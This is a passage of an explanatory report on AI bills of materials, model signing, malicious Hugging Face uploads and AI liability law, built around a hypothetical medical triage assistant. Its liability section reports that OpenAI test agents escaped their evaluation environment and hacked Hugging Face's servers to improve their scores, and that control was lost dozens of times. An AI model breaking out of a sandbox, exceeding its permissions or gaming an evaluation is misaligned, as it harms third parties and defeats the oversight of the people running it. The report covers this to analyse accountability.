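Hosted services are the hardest to record, because an unannounced update to the rented model in version A could make an accurate bill wrong. CISA's guidance acknowledges that issuing a new bill for every change to an online service could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. It would be more practical for the API provider to send an exact version number with each answer, which the triage company could save in its logs.

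### SPDX and CycloneDX

Two formats dominate ordinary software bills, and both now have fields for AI.

| | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A Linux Foundation project that began with software licences | A project of the security organisation OWASP |
| AI fields since | Version 3.0 (2024) | Version 1.5 (2023) |
| Models | An AI profile, with fields for training, limitations, test results and energy use | A machine-learning component with a model card attached |
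| Datasets | A separate profile, with fields for size, collection method, known bias and sensitive data | Data components, or entries in the model card |
| Links between them | Named relationships such as "trained on" and "tested on" | Datasets in the model card, and a record of the model's ancestors |
| Hosted services | No dedicated profile in version 3.0 | A separate list of services and the data they exchange |

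SPDX seems better for tracing which data went into which model. CycloneDX suits version A better because it can describe the rented model as a service, and it is convenient for a company that already has a model card. CISA recommends that organisations accept any widely used format, so the triage company may receive bills in both. It could lose details when converting one to the other, since the fields don't match exactly.

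### What the G7 agencies want in an AI bill

In May, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries agreed on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials, listing 50 elements in seven groups (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The bill itself | 10 | Author, date, signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, predecessor, training methods, licence |
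| Datasets | 10 | Origin, sensitivity, hash, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software libraries, hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, certificates, links to known weaknesses |
| Performance | 2 | Resistance to manipulation, uptime |

The list is voluntary. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), it supplements the ordinary SBOM fields. The group considered adding an element for how much a system decides on its own, which would be useful for AI agents, but left it out partly because countries may deal with autonomy differently. The group does not appear to have revised the list as of early December 2026, but ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cyber agency, predicts changes as AI develops.

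The agencies wrote the list for security, and it has no element for how accurate a model is at its job. The closest element is the model's description, which should cover "known weaknesses and limitations". If nobody had measured how often the triage model misses unusual heart attacks, the company could complete all 50 elements without mentioning the problem.

### A bill for the triage assistant

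The table shows a shortened bill for version B, the downloaded and fine-tuned model. It adds test results to the G7 elements.

| Field | Entry | Can the integrator fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| System, version and producer | Triage assistant 2.1, the triage company | Yes |
| Intended use | Suggesting how urgent emergency patients are | Yes |
| Base model | Name, version, publisher, 70 billion parameters | Yes |
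| Base model's hash | Calculated from the downloaded files | Yes |
| Base model's licence | Open licence, with a link to the text | Yes, but not whether the publisher had the necessary rights to the data |
| Base model's training data | 15 trillion tokens, detailed sources unknown | **No**, beyond what the publisher discloses |
| Publisher's tests | Scores on general tests, results for heart attacks unknown | **No**, beyond what the publisher discloses |
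| Fine-tuning data | 500 million tokens of emergency records, sensitive | Yes |
| How the hospitals selected and labelled the records | Unknown | **No**, unless the hospitals explain |
| Fine-tuning steps | Dates, settings and software | Yes |
| Fine-tuned weights | Version 2.1 and its hash | Yes |
| Tests of the finished assistant | Share of heart attacks rated "urgent", by type | Yes, if it ran the tests |
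| Software libraries | Every library, with its exact version | Yes, with a scanning tool |
| Cloud servers | Host and type of chip, firmware versions unknown | Partly |

The integrator can make up for the missing test results by testing the base model before fine-tuning it, but it can't reconstruct the training data. Wan and colleagues found that training data is among the subjects developers disclose least about. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A high score on a medical exam is much less impressive if the model has already seen the questions, so even when test results are reported, they can mislead the integrator.

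A bill for version A would have more gaps. The integrator never has the weights, so it can't calculate their hash and would enter "unknown" under the G7 guidance. That entry would be accurate, but it would hide that the API provider knows the hash. The integrator should keep a copy of its request for the information and of any refusal.

### What a signature proves

A hash can show that a file has changed, but not who published it. A criminal who can replace a model on a download page can probably also replace the hash printed next to it. A cryptographic signature solves this problem by linking the files to the publisher:

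1. The publisher calculates a hash for each of the model's files and puts the hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with a private key, a secret code that only the publisher should have.
3. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing AI models in April 2025. A valid signature proves that somebody with the publisher's key signed the exact files the user has. If the key is safe, the user knows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since it was signed.

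The signature doesn't prove that the model is safe. A publisher can sign a model that gives bad medical advice or contains a hidden trigger, and may not know about either. A signature is also useless if a thief has the key, and nearly useless if the user doesn't know which key belongs to the publisher.

Fine-tuning also causes difficulty because it changes the weights, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. The triage company can check the signature when it downloads the base model and then sign its own version, but a clinic would have to trust the company's word that its version came from that base model. Some tools reduce this problem by creating signed records during training. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) mentions one called AIBoMGen, which records the datasets, the computing environment and the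 hashes of the files.

The G7 list includes a signature on the bill and a hash of the model, but not a signature on the model. If the model's publisher writes and signs the bill, the missing signature hardly matters, because the signature on the bill covers the hash. But anyone can write and sign a bill for somebody else's model, and in that case the signature proves only who wrote the bill.

### Malicious and fake models

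Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face, and attackers have taken advantage of this.

In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. According to the firm's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added instructions to run a program that stole passwords. The page showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though the attackers had almost certainly inflated the number to make the model look popular.

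Fakes of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in large numbers in October. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that one of the most popular fakes contained no model and only did work for the attacker.

In November, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described a scan of all 3,273,389 public model pages on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. Two had malware hidden in the model file. The attackers later altered both files so that the model would output a request for users to run a command that released the malware.

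Five out of 3.3 million is reassuringly low, but the scan focused on a few tricks in one common file format and was not designed to find models that had learned to misbehave during training.

| Case | Would a bill have exposed it? | Would a signature have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake OpenAI model | Yes, if the user compared its producer and hashes with OpenAI's | Yes, if OpenAI signed the original and the user checked |
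| Fake Qwen2 | Yes, if the user had the real model's hash | Yes, if Alibaba signed the original and the user checked |
| Malware in a file from the start | No, because the hash would match the malicious file | No, because attackers can sign their own files |
| File altered after upload | Yes, if the user had recorded the earlier hash | Yes, unless the attackers signed the new file too |

Bills and signatures are good at exposing impostors and unexpected changes when the user has a reliable record to compare them with, but they offer little protection against a publisher who was dishonest from the start. A tool that generated a bill from the fake OpenAI page would have produced a legitimate-looking one, because the attackers had copied the model card that such tools read. HiddenLayer found the malicious code in a separate script, so a bill that listed only the weights would have missed it.

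### How much publishers disclose

Erfan and colleagues generated bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used an OWASP tool that collects information from a model's page, writes a CycloneDX bill and scores its completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7.

| Information | Share of bills that included it |
|---|---|
| Model's name and version | 100% |
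| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The average is inflated because about 20 of the points come from basic fields that the tool always fills in, such as the name of the format. Nearly all the bills contained a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

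However, the tool probably caused some of the gaps. Many model cards explain what the model is for, so it is unlikely that none of almost 98,000 did. Erfan and colleagues accept that the tool's extraction method may have affected the results. Some of the fields that were always empty, such as the type of autonomy, come from SPDX's AI profile, although the tool writes CycloneDX bills.

Among models with both a research paper and a list of datasets, 49% disclosed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. The triage company could quickly narrow down its choice of base model by checking for a paper and a dataset list.

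Licence records are also poor. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which require anyone redistributing the work to keep the licence text and copyright notices. Of these models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications on GitHub, where programmers have followed these customs for much longer, 74.2% had both.

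*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed licences along 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. One model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label and appears in 1,656 applications. Of its 21 listed training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms.

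Restrictions on harmful uses, like those in Stable Diffusion's licence, usually disappear as well. In chains where every part had a licence, only 4.2% of applications built on a model with an AI-specific licence kept that type of licence. Of 321 licensed applications that use the programming model StarCoder, 314 had dropped that type of licence. A clinic's software supplier could therefore use a model whose licence forbids medical decisions without ever seeing the ban.

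These figures don't show how many companies broke the law. An application's own code can have a different licence from a model it downloads, so a change of label isn't necessarily a violation. The sample is also unusual, because Jewitt and colleagues could trace only models that declare their training data, which make up just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. The other 93% may have better or worse licence records, but for most of them, an integrator couldn't fill in the training data field from the model's listing.

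### Where bills and audits are compulsory

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 has required manufacturers to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting. Most of its other duties apply from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to draw up a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. They must give it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it.

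This duty is narrower than the guidance from CISA and the G7. The bill must cover at least the product's top-level components, so the manufacturer may leave out a library inside another library. The Act was not written with training data in mind, and a manufacturer could probably comply without listing any. The Act covers remote processing only if the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for it, so it may not cover a model that another company runs behind an API.

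The triage assistant might not need a bill under this Act, because the Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules. In the United States, by contrast, companies have had to include a software bill in their applications to the Food and Drug Administration for internet-connected medical devices since 2023. The AI Act and the Code of Practice's documentation form both require much of the information that an AI bill would contain, but neither requires a bill in SPDX or CycloneDX.

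Public buyers can demand more than the law requires. A public hospital could refuse to buy the triage assistant without a bill of materials for each release, and American federal agencies can ask for bills of materials in their contracts. CISA encourages buyers to do this, but its guidance isn't binding. A hospital that asks should specify the AI fields it wants, because otherwise it may get an ordinary software list that gives the model a single line.

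Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers, which train the most advanced models, from 2028. An auditor with access to the developer's records could check facts that an integrator has to mark as unknown. But an audit of the developer doesn't test the triage assistant, and the integrator benefits only if it can see the relevant findings. The publisher of a smaller open-weight model may not face an audit.

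### Does a list help anyone who has been harmed?

Critics can fairly object that a bill of materials is only a list. Naming the base model's publisher doesn't make the publisher owe the patient anything, and a company could produce a flawless bill and treat it as a substitute for testing. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a bill isn't enough even for security, and that companies need to connect it to tools that look for weaknesses.

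The objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary software. A hospital can search its bills of materials for a dangerous library because security researchers give known weaknesses reference numbers. A model's tendency to miss heart attacks without chest pain is unlikely to have such a number. Even a complete list of the hospital records and training steps used to build the model wouldn't show how they combined to produce the mistake.

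But a bill can supply some of the evidence that a claim for compensation needs. It would identify the integrator, the base model and its publisher, so the patient's lawyer would know whom to consider suing besides the clinic. The hash would let an expert confirm they were testing the right base model. Cen and colleagues call mapping the links between organisations a necessary step towards better accountability. Their map leaves out private deals, so it can't replace a bill.

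Gaps in a bill can also be evidence. If the integrator recorded that it didn't know how the base model performed on heart attacks and sold the assistant without testing this, the patient has a good argument that it was careless. That gives companies a reason to keep their bills vague, much as the *Garcia* ruling gave them a reason not to study risks. Courts and regulators can discourage this by treating a missing record at least as severely as an unfavourable one. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly does this through its presumption against companies that withhold evidence.

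Bills of materials are most useful when the dispute is about which component a product contained, who made it or whether someone had changed it. For a dispute about the model's behaviour, test results matter more, and they are often missing. The integrator also needs to record which release each clinic was using and when, because a bill for version 2.1 is little help to a patient if nobody can tell whether the clinic was running that version when the harm occurred.

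## New statutes and proposals for dividing liability

From a complete bill of materials, the triage patient's lawyer could learn which companies to consider suing, but not which of them has to pay. Legislators in California, Washington and Brussels have been working on that question for years. It became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

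### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could hack, with the filters that normally stop its models from hacking turned off. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find data that would help them score better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports an estimate that about 700 agents took part. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

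Two lawsuits followed in San Francisco. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued on 29 September and accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. It wants a court order against further intrusions, not damages. Because LASST was not hacked, it has to show its own injury. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the group relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this argument more plausible.

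California itself sued on 16 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in tests. The state wants an injunction, OpenAI's gains from the alleged violations, and fines of $2,500 per violation. Eighty violations would cost OpenAI $200,000, but the total could be much higher if the court counts each person OpenAI allegedly misled as a separate violation. OpenAI calls the first lawsuit meritless and says California's singles it out for a problem that all the major labs have. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

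Hugging Face has not joined LASST's case, and neither lawsuit seeks compensation for it. LASST's founder blamed unspecified "structural reasons" for the company's inaction. Businesses often avoid suing companies they have to work with, and OpenAI (2026) described itself and Hugging Face as partners in dealing with the incident.

The intrusion revived the liability debate partly because existing rules did not cover it. The EU's strict liability for products compensates only individuals, and OpenAI had not yet sold the model to anyone. But OpenAI had both built the model and run the agents, so nobody had to divide the blame between a developer and a customer. A law written with this incident in mind might therefore do little for the triage patient, whose injury involves several companies.

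### Whom each rule would make pay

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who could have to pay | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | When the victim proves an ordinary claim |
| AI LEAD Act | US Senate bill from September 2025, not law | Developers, and some deployers | When a defective AI product causes harm |
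| Bipartisan Senate push | Proposal from September 2026, not law | Makers and users of advanced models | When someone misuses a model or an agent goes rogue |
| Sam Altman's framework | A suggestion | Companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own | Not settled |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 | A provider or user that was at fault | When its fault probably influenced the AI's output |

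AB 316, codified as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the final vote in the state Assembly was 78 to 0. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who sponsored the law, presented it as a response to chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves.

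In version B of the triage example, the publisher developed the base model, the integrator modified it and the clinic used the result, so the law covers all three. But it expressly allows them to dispute causation and foreseeability and to blame each other. The publisher can argue that fine-tuning caused the mistake, and the integrator can argue that the nurse should have noticed it. The patient also has to prove negligence in the usual way, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

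The exception for foreseeability could let a company revive part of the old excuse by saying that it isn't blaming the AI, but that nobody could have predicted what the AI did. *Law at the Speed of AI* answers this well by arguing that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. Negligence law requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not exactly how it will happen. A triage company can foresee that its assistant will underrate some heart attacks even if it can't say which ones.

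AB 316 also does not change California's existing rules for sharing damages. In most negligence cases, each defendant can be liable for all of the victim's financial loss but only for its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Suppose a California court awards a patient $600,000 for lost income and medical costs and $300,000 for pain and suffering. It finds the integrator two thirds responsible and the publisher one third, and the integrator is bankrupt. The patient can collect the full $600,000 plus $100,000 for pain and suffering from the publisher, but loses the remaining $200,000.

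**The AI LEAD Act** would go much further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let victims sue developers over unsafe designs, missing warnings, broken promises about the product and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer that substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it would be liable like a developer.

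Under the bill, a clinic that uses the assistant as instructed would normally not be liable. The integrator in version B would be liable because it built the assistant and retrained the model, and the publisher might be liable too if the base model was defective. The bill therefore separates developers from deployers better than it separates one developer from another, and dividing liability between developers is the main difficulty in version B. The bill would also restrict contracts in which developers unreasonably limit their liability to deployers, which could help customers facing caps like the €60,000 one in version A.

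**The Senate push** came the day after LASST sued. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Holding users liable makes sense when a company sends a poorly controlled agent onto the internet. It would be harder to justify for a clinic that bought a certified product and followed the instructions, so much would depend on how a bill defined misuse. The prospect of prison may worry executives more than a fine their company pays, but a conviction would not by itself compensate the patient.

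**Altman's framework** would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested it after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to a Politico report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would cover OpenAI and its closest rivals, and could apply before they released a model. It would probably not cover the triage assistant, because a model can misjudge a heart attack without being good at hacking. The framework could also become outdated as cheaper models become capable of hacking.

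**The EU's AI Liability Directive** would have made negligence easier to prove. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, alongside what became the new Product Liability Directive. Victims would still have had to show that a company was at fault. If they also showed that the fault probably influenced the AI's output, and that the output caused their damage, the court would have presumed the link between the fault and the output unless the company disproved it.

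The proposal covered several harms that the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as discrimination, as long as national law provided compensation for them. It also let courts order companies the victim wasn't suing to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In version B, the patient could have sued the clinic and obtained the integrator's test results, but probably not the publisher's records. This rule applied to the providers and users of the high-risk system, and the publisher had supplied only a model.

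The European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn directive on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, while the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But Axel Voss, a member of her own group, sees gaps in the law, according to Jahangir's guest Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute. Only the Commission can formally propose the directive again, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says the AI Act is enough.

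### Four ways to divide the loss

These proposals reflect different ideas about who should pay. To compare them, suppose the patient in version B loses €900,000. The base model was already poor at recognising unusual heart attacks and fine-tuning made it worse, but experts cannot tell how much each contributed to the loss.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, should pay for it. Writing about the Hugging Face intrusion, the California Attorney General similarly argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

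In version B, the cheapest way to prevent the mistake depends on how many companies use the model. Suppose the integrator could fix its assistant for €50,000, while the publisher would have to spend €500,000 to fix the base model. If there is only one triage product, the integrator should pay. If a hundred companies build similar products, fixing them all separately would cost €5 million, ten times as much as fixing the base model. The publisher may not know how many such companies there are, and a court would struggle to estimate these costs years later.

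Another approach makes each company liable for the layer it controls. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* divides an AI system into five layers: choosing the goal, training, deployment, use, and later supervision. A company's responsibility for its layer depends on how specific its choices were and what harm it could foresee. The integrator would probably bear most of the loss because it chose emergency triage and the hospital records, while the publisher made general choices about a model for many purposes.

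This seems fair, but it gives little guidance on the exact shares. The paper lists the division of responsibility among many contributors as one of four gaps in existing law. A patient who has to prove which layer failed may get nothing, because both companies can truthfully say the evidence is unclear.

Courts can avoid that result by making the companies liable together and requiring each to prove its share. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The injured man could not show whose shot it was. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove he had not caused the injury. In version B, the patient could collect €900,000 from either company, and if neither could prove its share, a court might divide the loss equally at €450,000 each.

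The rule gives companies a good reason to keep training records and old versions of their models. But the comparison is limited because both hunters had been careless. A court would first have to find that the publisher had also done something wrong or supplied something defective. Otherwise, a company could owe €900,000 merely because someone else had used its model.

A compensation fund would pay the patient without deciding which company was to blame. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. Patients do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A similar fund for triage assistants could charge for each rating. If, in a year, 20 patients received €900,000 each and clinics requested 36 million ratings, the fund would need €18 million, or 50 cents per rating.

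But if the fee is the same 50 cents for every assistant, a company gains nothing by making its product safer. The fund could charge higher rates for assistants that make more mistakes, or reclaim money from careless companies. The fund would still have to decide whether the four-hour wait caused the patient's heart damage, which is often the hardest medical question in such a case.

| Principle | Who pays the patient | Who bears the €900,000 |
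|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | The integrator, or the publisher if many products share the fault | The same company |
| Control of the faulty layer | Whichever company the patient can prove was responsible | Each company for its own layer, or the patient if the evidence is unclear |
| Shared liability, with the burden of proof on the companies | Either company | €450,000 each, if neither can prove its share |
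| Compensation fund | The fund | All triage products, through the levy |

The rules in the table differ most on the publisher, which could owe nothing, half or everything for the same accident. Shared liability seems to fit the facts of version B best, because the companies could have kept the evidence and the patient could not. It would be much less fair to a university that released the model for research. A fund would help when the integrator is bankrupt and the publisher did nothing wrong, but it would be a poor replacement for liability because both companies would have less reason to test their work.

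### What economic models predict

The standard economic model of accidents, which the economist Steven Shavell helped to develop, assumes that companies know the risks, can pay for the harm and choose whatever costs them least. A company will then take any precaution that costs less than the damages it expects to avoid.

Suppose the publisher could prevent the patient's injury, which costs €900,000, with €400,000 of extra testing. The testing is worthwhile for society, but if the publisher expects to pay only a third of the damages, it would spend €400,000 to save €300,000, so it doesn't test. Dividing the loss in fixed shares can therefore leave everyone with too little reason to be careful, even when the shares are fair. In theory, a negligence rule avoids this problem by making a company liable if it skips a worthwhile precaution, but the court then has to know which precautions were worthwhile.

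Companies can also solve the problem by contract. The integrator would save €600,000 if the publisher tested the model, so it should be willing to contribute €200,000 to the cost. The publisher would then spend €200,000 to save €300,000. This could work between the companies in version A, because they already have a contract. In version B, the publisher doesn't know the integrator exists, and other companies could use the improved model without contributing.

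Start-ups often cannot pay the damages they owe. If an integrator has €200,000 in assets and no insurance, a €900,000 award costs it no more than a €200,000 award would. It will not spend €300,000 on a precaution, however much harm that would prevent. This is a strong argument for requiring such companies to carry insurance, or for letting patients sue a richer supplier as well.

Few economic models deal specifically with AI supply chains. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) studied one model provider and two competing companies that pay to fine-tune and run its model on the provider's servers. The triage company would be in a similar position if it fine-tuned a rented model in version A. The paper calculates how several policies would affect the value consumers get beyond the price they pay.

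| Policy | Effect on consumers |
|---|---|
| More competition on price | Helps only if computing or data preparation is expensive |
| Subsidies for computing | Help only if those costs are low |
| More competition on quality | Always helps, but reduces the downstream companies' profits and raises the provider's |

Price competition can backfire because it reduces what a company earns from a better product, so the company spends less on fine-tuning and quality falls. As computing costs fall, promoting price competition may stop helping consumers, while subsidies may start to help them.

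Qian and colleagues did not study liability, and their model has no accidents or injured patients, so it would be risky to conclude that making integrators pay damages would reduce quality in the same way. Damages lower an integrator's profits, but they also make a safer product more profitable than a dangerous one. The result on quality competition is more useful here. If clinics could easily compare how often triage assistants miss heart attacks, companies would have a reason to improve their products before anyone sued them. Those comparisons would also help a court decide a case if someone did sue.

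### The case against new liability rules

Opponents of new rules can point out that the law already applies to AI. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, from the privacy group EPIC, makes this argument about consumer protection and privacy, although it does so to support lawsuits against AI companies. The two California cases over Hugging Face rely mostly on laws much older than AI agents. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* also concludes that existing law is sufficient for most cases. The gaps it identifies are dividing responsibility, proving fault inside an opaque model, harms that appear only after release, and remedies too slow for the technology.

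Those gaps are fairly large for the triage patient, who faces at least the first two. The Hugging Face lawsuits are also weak evidence that existing law is enough, because no court has decided them and a win in either would probably bring Hugging Face no money. Kokalari's argument that the AI Act suffices has the same problem, since the Act provides for penalties against companies but not compensation for the people they harm.

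The objection that liability would discourage open releases is more persuasive. Suppose a thousand companies build products on one model, and each year one of them causes a €900,000 injury for which the model's supplier owes a third, or €300,000. An API provider could cover that by charging each customer €300 more a year. The publisher of a free model has no customers to charge, so it might withdraw the model or offer it only through a paid API.

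Legislators could reduce this risk by exempting non-commercial research, as the Product Liability Directive largely does. Other publishers would be easier to insure if their liability covered only faults they could have found before release.

Small integrators have a similar complaint. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that strict liability for agents would discourage companies from using them unless companies could also manage and insure the risk. If the products are harmless, that would be a real loss. It is less clear that a company should sell an emergency triage assistant that no insurer will cover, although insurers may also refuse because a technology is new and they have no accident data.

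New liability could also strengthen the incentive, already visible in *Garcia*, not to study or discuss risks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect company lawyers to discourage public warnings about AI for this reason. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. Legislators could protect safety research in the same way. But then the triage patient might be unable to use the publisher's tests, which could be the only proof that the publisher knew its model missed unusual heart attacks.
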